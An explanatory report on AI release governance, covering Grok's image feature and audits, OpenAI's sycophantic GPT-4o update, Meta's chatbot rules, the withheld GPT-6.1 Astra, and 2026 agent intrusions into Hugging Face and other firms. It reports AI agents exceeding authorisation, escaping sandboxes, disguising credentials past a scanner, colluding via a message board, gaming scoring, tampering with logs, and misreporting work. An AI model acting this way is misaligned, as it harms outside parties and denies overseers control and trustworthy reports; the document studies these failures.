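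X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on these points, saying that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Changing auditors is legal, and some European rules for other audits require it from time to time. But BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to avoid conclusions about duties the Commission is investigating, so X could expect fewer conclusions about those duties from BDO.

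BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the ten months to 30 June 2025. BDO gave no conclusion on 10 of the 75 requirements it considered, including the duties to identify and reduce risks, because the Commission might hold evidence that BDO had not seen. The overall opinion was formally "Negative", but BDO said it would have been "Positive with comments" without these gaps.

Some of the positive conclusions are nearly as uninformative. The Act requires X's compliance officers to ensure that the company identifies all its risks and takes effective measures against them. BDO rated this requirement "Positive" after making inquiries and inspecting a document that assigned the task to the compliance team, which doesn't establish whether the team carried it out. To assess whether X's board had devoted enough resources to managing risk, BDO inspected what was apparently a list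 of staff, though X has blacked out all of the description except "and their titles".

The audits did not make up for Grok's absence from X's assessments. FTI could catch the omissions it found because the Act names recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and data. Grok is not on that list, so an auditor would have had to decide that the chatbot belonged in the assessment and then fault X for leaving it out. BDO's terms made this less likely because they left X responsible for interpreting its own obligations and developing benchmarks for them. BDO's audit period ended six months before the image feature launched, so its audit could not have covered that feature, but Grok was already answering users on X during that period.

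In terms of the five features of independence, X chose and paid its auditor, the auditor saw internal documents, the law set the scope, and X had to publish the result with redactions. The auditor could not delay a launch, and X could ignore its recommendations if it gave reasons. In 2026 the Commission got stronger terms, though not for Grok, when it settled a separate dispute with X about advertising and access to data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) provides for an outside audit whose recommendations X must implement in full.

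### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, in part to determine whether X had made that update (Ofcom, 2026). *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that platforms must write risk assessments but need not send them to the regulator unless it asks. A missing assessment can therefore go unnoticed until something has gone wrong.

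Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. It is concentrating on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. It has not issued a provisional notice, which must come before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

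The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The case covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). The case was still undecided on 3 December, the same week that a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle argues that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. She also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to ease off.

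xAI also faces lawsuits. Vergnolle mentions a complaint that the company omitted "industry-standard guardrails" and an accusation that it trained its model on child abuse images. These remain allegations. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* and National Technology News describe. In March, Le Monde reported that the French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

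### What the company could have known before launch

BDO warned in its audit that risk assessments rely on known risks and may miss unprecedented events. That is a reasonable excuse for some failures, but people were already using AI to undress others in photographs. X had a procedure for responding when AI-generated nudes of real people spread on its network, and in August 2025 it wrote that such tools made this abuse more likely. The staff who wrote that had enough information to question the image feature four months later.

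xAI could also have found out by trying it. A tester with photographs of a few consenting colleagues could have asked Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and would have had an answer within an hour. Testing for sexual images of children is harder, because making them is a crime in many countries even as a test. But a tool that readily undresses adults is reason enough to block edits of real people until the company has a reliable way to protect children. An outside tester could have run the same experiment, provided that xAI gave access to the finished feature and not just the model. The regulators had no such chance, since they would have needed to know that the launch was coming.

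The antisemitic posts of July 2025 best fit the first of the four types of governance failure, in which nobody looked for the risk. A test of the updated account would probably have exposed the problem, and there is no sign that xAI ran one. The late system card belongs to the fourth type, late reporting, though it was less serious than hiding a known danger.

The launch of the image feature also looks like the first type on the public evidence. Internal records could change that if regulators obtain them. If they showed that management overrode a warning, the launch would be the second type, and if they showed a decision to permit such images, it would be the third. Vergnolle leans towards the third, writing that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI did market a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator, but promoting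 racy pictures is different from approving pictures of real people without their consent.

Leaving the feature on is harder to excuse than launching it. The images were appearing publicly on the company's own network from 31 December, and Ofcom was asking about them from 5 January. X's managers knew about the problem by then, whatever they had known before the launch, so those last few days belong to the second type. X restricted the feature on 8 January and could have done so a week earlier.

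## The decision to release: GPT-4o, Meta's chatbot rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results only help if the people who decide on a launch see them and act on them. On the public evidence, nobody at xAI looked for the problems that Grok caused. In the next three cases, people inside the company had relevant information before the public did. OpenAI launched an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 although some of its testers had doubts. Meta approved written rules that let its chatbots flirt with children. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

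### How evidence reaches the people who decide

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one bad launch. Before updating a model in ChatGPT, the company collected four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
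| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers found its behaviour "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of real users | Users seemed to like it |

These checks did not carry equal weight. The safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. A tester's unease had no formal effect, so somebody had to weigh it against three sets of encouraging numbers.

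OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to consider a change in a model's personality. In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch and names no person or committee, so outsiders can't tell how senior the decision-makers were or whether they heard the testers' doubts first-hand.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

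The cause was how OpenAI trained the model. During reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's answers with several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.80 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

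OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it compared users' reactions through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the test measured that same approval. Users who enjoy a flattering answer may not discover until much later that the advice was bad.

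The hands-on testers came closest to finding the problem, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had produced a test that a new version had to pass.

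OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against the testers' impressions. It launched the model because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, half the time X took to first restrict Grok's image feature.

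Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a version early. These changes were sensible, but they gave outsiders no way to confirm that the company was checking itself more carefully.

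The update best fits the first type of governance failure, in which nobody looked for the risk. OpenAI had a reason to test for sycophancy and the means to do it. The update also partly fits the second type, because the company launched it despite its testers' doubts. But overriding a vague doubt is less serious than overriding a specific warning, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little.

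An outsider who saw only the scores would probably have approved the launch, but one who also read the testers' comments, the list of training changes and the Model Spec would have had good reason to ask for a sycophancy test first. The test would likely have taken days rather than months. But OpenAI used outside testers mainly for frontier models and risky new features, not for routine updates like this one.

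### What the lawsuits allege

The update was live for less than a week, and most of the lawsuits over GPT-4o concern the model's behaviour over a much longer period. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed the best-known suit in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o ahead of a competitor in May 2024. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

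By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

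The states also challenge the release process. They argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT's safety testing was adequate, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If the cases proceed, the states may obtain internal test results and launch records that no outside evaluator has seen.

OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. According to figures the company gave Levy (2026) for *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenage users use the chatbot for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Those figures help describe typical use, but they are little guide to the few teenagers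 who talk to it for hours about suicide. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate the teenage version. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested that version and said some of its protections did not work as intended.

The claims in the lawsuits are so far only allegations. By OpenAI's own account, it launched the April update without testing it for sycophancy and despite testers' doubts. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the update, or GPT-4o in general, injured a particular person.

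### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that might have caught the GPT-4o fault. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, and removes identifying details.
2. It deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write one in its place.
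3. Automated checks look for known kinds of bad behaviour in the new replies and search for unfamiliar ones.
4. The share of bad replies becomes a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after launch, which OpenAI can later compare with what happens.

The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance so it could not adjust them afterwards. For other models, it worked out what the method would have predicted. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less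 common 92% of the time.

OpenAI's usual tests for launch decisions use deliberately difficult prompts. They are good for testing how a model behaves under attack, but they were worse than the simulation at forecasting behaviours whose frequency changed substantially after launch. The simulation would also have exposed a fault in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI called "calculator hacking", where the model used a web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the chats it studied, so there is little evidence yet of how many new faults the method would find.

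Another advantage is that the model has less reason to suspect a test. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge where conversations came from, it classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. By contrast, it correctly identified some traditional tests almost every time.

The method might have stopped the GPT-4o update, because sycophancy is common enough to show up in a sample of this size and real conversations contain many of the weak business plans and angry messages that provoke it. But somebody would have had to include sycophancy among the behaviours to look for, unless the automated search flagged it. OpenAI also replays only one reply at a time, so it can see how a new model answers someone who is already deluded, but not how that model would have shaped the conversation over the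 preceding month.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

Outsiders can only partly reproduce the method, because OpenAI keeps users' conversations private. When the company replaced them with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful. If OpenAI allowed it, an outside evaluator could get closer to the company's accuracy by running the test on OpenAI's systems, without removing any conversations from them.

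Even with a better forecast, the company must also decide whether to launch. OpenAI extended the method to coding agents by replaying 120,000 sessions from its own employees, with another model imitating the files and websites that the agents would have used. It found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories but released it anyway. The company may have had good reasons, such as the faults being minor, but the forecast did not include a threshold for unacceptable misbehaviour.

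### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Testers compare a model's answers with a standard, so they won't find out from their tests if the standard is bad. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots.

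The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample reply that Meta classed as acceptable, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had considered where to set the limit. Reuters also found that the rules allowed chatbots to give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

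According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that enforcement had been uneven.

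Some of this defence is plausible. The document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal, and people who approve 200 pages may not read every example. The extracts also don't show how often a chatbot spoke to a child in this way. But the approvers either read the passage and accepted it or approved it without reading it, in which case their approval meant very little. This is the third type of governance failure, in which a company approves harmful conduct as policy.

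In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing contrived, but restricted the behaviour on those accounts. Reporters with ordinary accounts could find the behaviour, but not the rules behind it. The rules matter because it is much harder for a company to dismiss a bad answer as a glitch when its own lawyers have approved it in writing.

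An outsider would have had reason to object on first reading the rules, even without technical knowledge or access to the model. Meta's quick retreat suggests that its managers could not defend the rules once others had seen them. In this case, being able to read the rules and free to publish them mattered more than the power to delay a release.

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies that month to warn them about harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The order did not find that any company had broken the law. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid conversations with teenagers that were romantic or about self-harm, and in January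 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in a child safety lawsuit against the company. The messages indicated that safety staff had warned about romantic chatbots for minors and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls. Meta said the state had chosen documents selectively. If New Mexico's account is right, the episode also belongs to the second type, because management overrode a specific warning.

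The largest legal result against Meta is an $18 billion settlement the company agreed to in August 2026. Fortune reports that it ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement shows how much child safety claims can cost a company, but it is not a ruling on the chatbot rules.

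### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. The new model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the launch, and the company confirmed it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

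Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model did more than people had asked without checking back with them. These faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because someone who gives an agent a day's work usually can't watch every step and has to rely on its report.

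Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers and describes it as a delay. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one. For customers, this meant a wait of several weeks. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The card includes a section on one form of deception.

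This was a success for OpenAI's internal process. Staff found a fault, the information reached people with the power to act, and they stopped a launch that was only weeks away. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a release. When it released that update in April 2025, the company had no specific test for the update's main fault and set aside its testers' impressions. By September 2026 it was measuring honesty and obedience to instructions in detail. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

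People who believe companies can police themselves have a good argument here. OpenAI's staff had the finished model, private usage data and knowledge of how they had trained it. An outside reviewer would have known less, and might have taken longer to reach the same conclusion or missed the fault. OpenAI stopped without a law forcing it to. There may also be other successes that the public hasn't heard about, since companies rarely announce products they have decided not to sell. A list of public scandals will therefore make self-policing look worse than it is.

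Still, the circumstances made it easier than usual for OpenAI to cancel the launch. It already had a strong model on sale that was less than four weeks old, and the day after the cancellation Wheatley (2026) reported on a cheaper model from the same generation in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. The company was also under intense scrutiny, because its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been if OpenAI had faced less scrutiny and a competitor had been ahead.

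OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as an ethical one, because customers who pay for a coding agent will be angry if it lies about its work or changes things they told it to leave alone. With the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the commercial reason favored release, because trial users liked it. A company's incentives protect better against faults that annoy customers than against faults that please them or harm other people.

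An outsider with the test results would have had reason to object to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI reached the same conclusion, so the power to delay the launch would have added nothing in this case. However, Jain's statement gives no scores or threshold, so the public can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether OpenAI would apply the same limit to a model it needed more. The decision also depended on researchers who were willing to raise concerns, so OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers the following month is relevant to how much anyone can rely on the company's next release decision.

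## Models used inside the company before release: the agent intrusions of 2026

The planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI a point at which it could decide to hold the model back, but some models are never launched. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review tied to public launch would not have covered it.

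### Harm before the launch review

An agent that can run code and get onto the internet can harm people outside the company during training, testing or internal use. Tests of hacking ability increase the danger because developers turn off some safeguards to see everything the model can do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, described OpenAI's testing as "totally normal" in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). With those safeguards off, the company relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. If the sandbox fails, a capable model with few restrictions can reach those systems.

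The gap extends beyond hacking tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a September briefing that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Holding the launch review earlier would solve only part of this problem, because the review relies on test results and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Someone therefore has to judge the sandbox and the monitoring before testing starts, with only a rough idea of what the model can do.

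OpenAI had already had trouble with internal use that year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available internally on a limited basis. Staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published the results on GitHub, following a public benchmark's conflicting instructions. In another task, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. Earlier models usually gave up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's tests had not caught the new behaviour.

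OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI judged minor, so it restored limited access. This was a reasonable response, and it worked because few people had access and somebody was watching. But Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that monitoring whole sessions should be standard, and was surprised that OpenAI hadn't done it before.

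### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and many agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They used a shared internal service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July.

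The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what people at the company knew:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during a training run | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
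| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI |
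| 16–17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to the Hugging Face link on 20 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also misused accounts on other services. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the agents altered its public models, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

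Hugging Face investigated the attack without knowing who was responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model that it ran itself, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had turned off the attacking agents' safety filters for the test.

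OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, because the alert on 19 July concerned their activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but it had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports. OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next.

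### What OpenAI missed

The clearest missed opportunity came on 27 June. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through a company service and using it to move around the network, but the test continued. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. They repaired the flaws that staff had found, removed the shared credentials and let testing resume on 7 July. The agents regained internet access within about a day.

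OpenAI acknowledged in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report published alongside it, the company wrote that they "could have". The summary's wording seems fairer, at least for the decisions in June and July.

OpenAI also examined whether the safeguards on its public products would have helped. The filters that block hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work, but they would have made the test useless. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's coding product uses a second model to review risky actions, and this model would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. Those two measures might also affect test results, so leaving them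 out was understandable.

Leaving out monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't make a model less capable, so OpenAI could have used one without spoiling the measurement. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

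That estimate may reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to this kind of behaviour during the investigation. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. The security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff who responded let the test continue.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and is training agents to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, the change that most directly addresses the July failure. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Even after these major steps, OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training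 again, Gioino reports.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the July events, an early example of assessors working inside a developer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at the company on behalf of the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. They found that the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

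The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But the company limited what they looked at. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but even that leaves out late May, when staff first saw the forbidden internet access. The investigation also concentrated on the agents' behaviour, leaving OpenAI to explain for itself why people let the test continue in June and restarted it in July. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

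### Anthropic's agents and three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six.

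The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Claude was looking for a hidden piece of information and treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

The results varied:

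- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of company data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in. The model had considered whether this was the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not.
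- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is plausible for much of what happened, since the company had given the models false information and told them to attack. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wants. The company is somewhat encouraged that the newest model decided to stop, but admits that three isolated cases are a weak basis for comparing models.

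As at OpenAI, the usual filters and monitoring were off, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. It has since added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). An outside partner supplied the misconfigured environment, so bringing in outsiders to run a test doesn't by itself make the test safe, and someone still has to check their systems.

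Google then disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, as Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The three developers with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have now all reported such intrusions. These reports don't show that the three are the most careless developers, since they may run more of these tests than their competitors or be more willing to check the records and publish what they find.

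### Were the agents only doing their job?

Some experts think "rogue" is the wrong word for the OpenAI agents. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). There is no sign that the models wanted to hurt Hugging Face or had a long-term plan of their own.

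Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the models had not developed malicious goals. But he told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, and that "rogue" fits behaviour so far beyond what OpenAI intended.

The agents' written reasoning supports Hobbhahn on this point. OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could build an attack by itself, and the agents were trying to get a high score without building one. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others saw the same message board and refused to take part, so the task didn't force agents to participate. Most agents already had the correct answers, but they continued because they thought the scoring system would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

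The agents' lack of malice did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face, and it makes such attacks harder to prevent. If agents attacked companies only when they had hostile goals, developers could concentrate on finding and removing those goals. Here, an impossible task and persistence were enough to lead to a break-in. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a problem, and customers pay for agents that keep working on hard problems.

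### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the intrusions because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, after the incidents took place.

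On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. On this view, Hugging Face could still seek compensation from OpenAI under ordinary law. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers need to experiment to learn what a model can do, and a law that made testing risky might encourage them to test less.

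Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. OpenAI's case is harder to describe entirely as research on an unreleased product, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack alongside the prototype.

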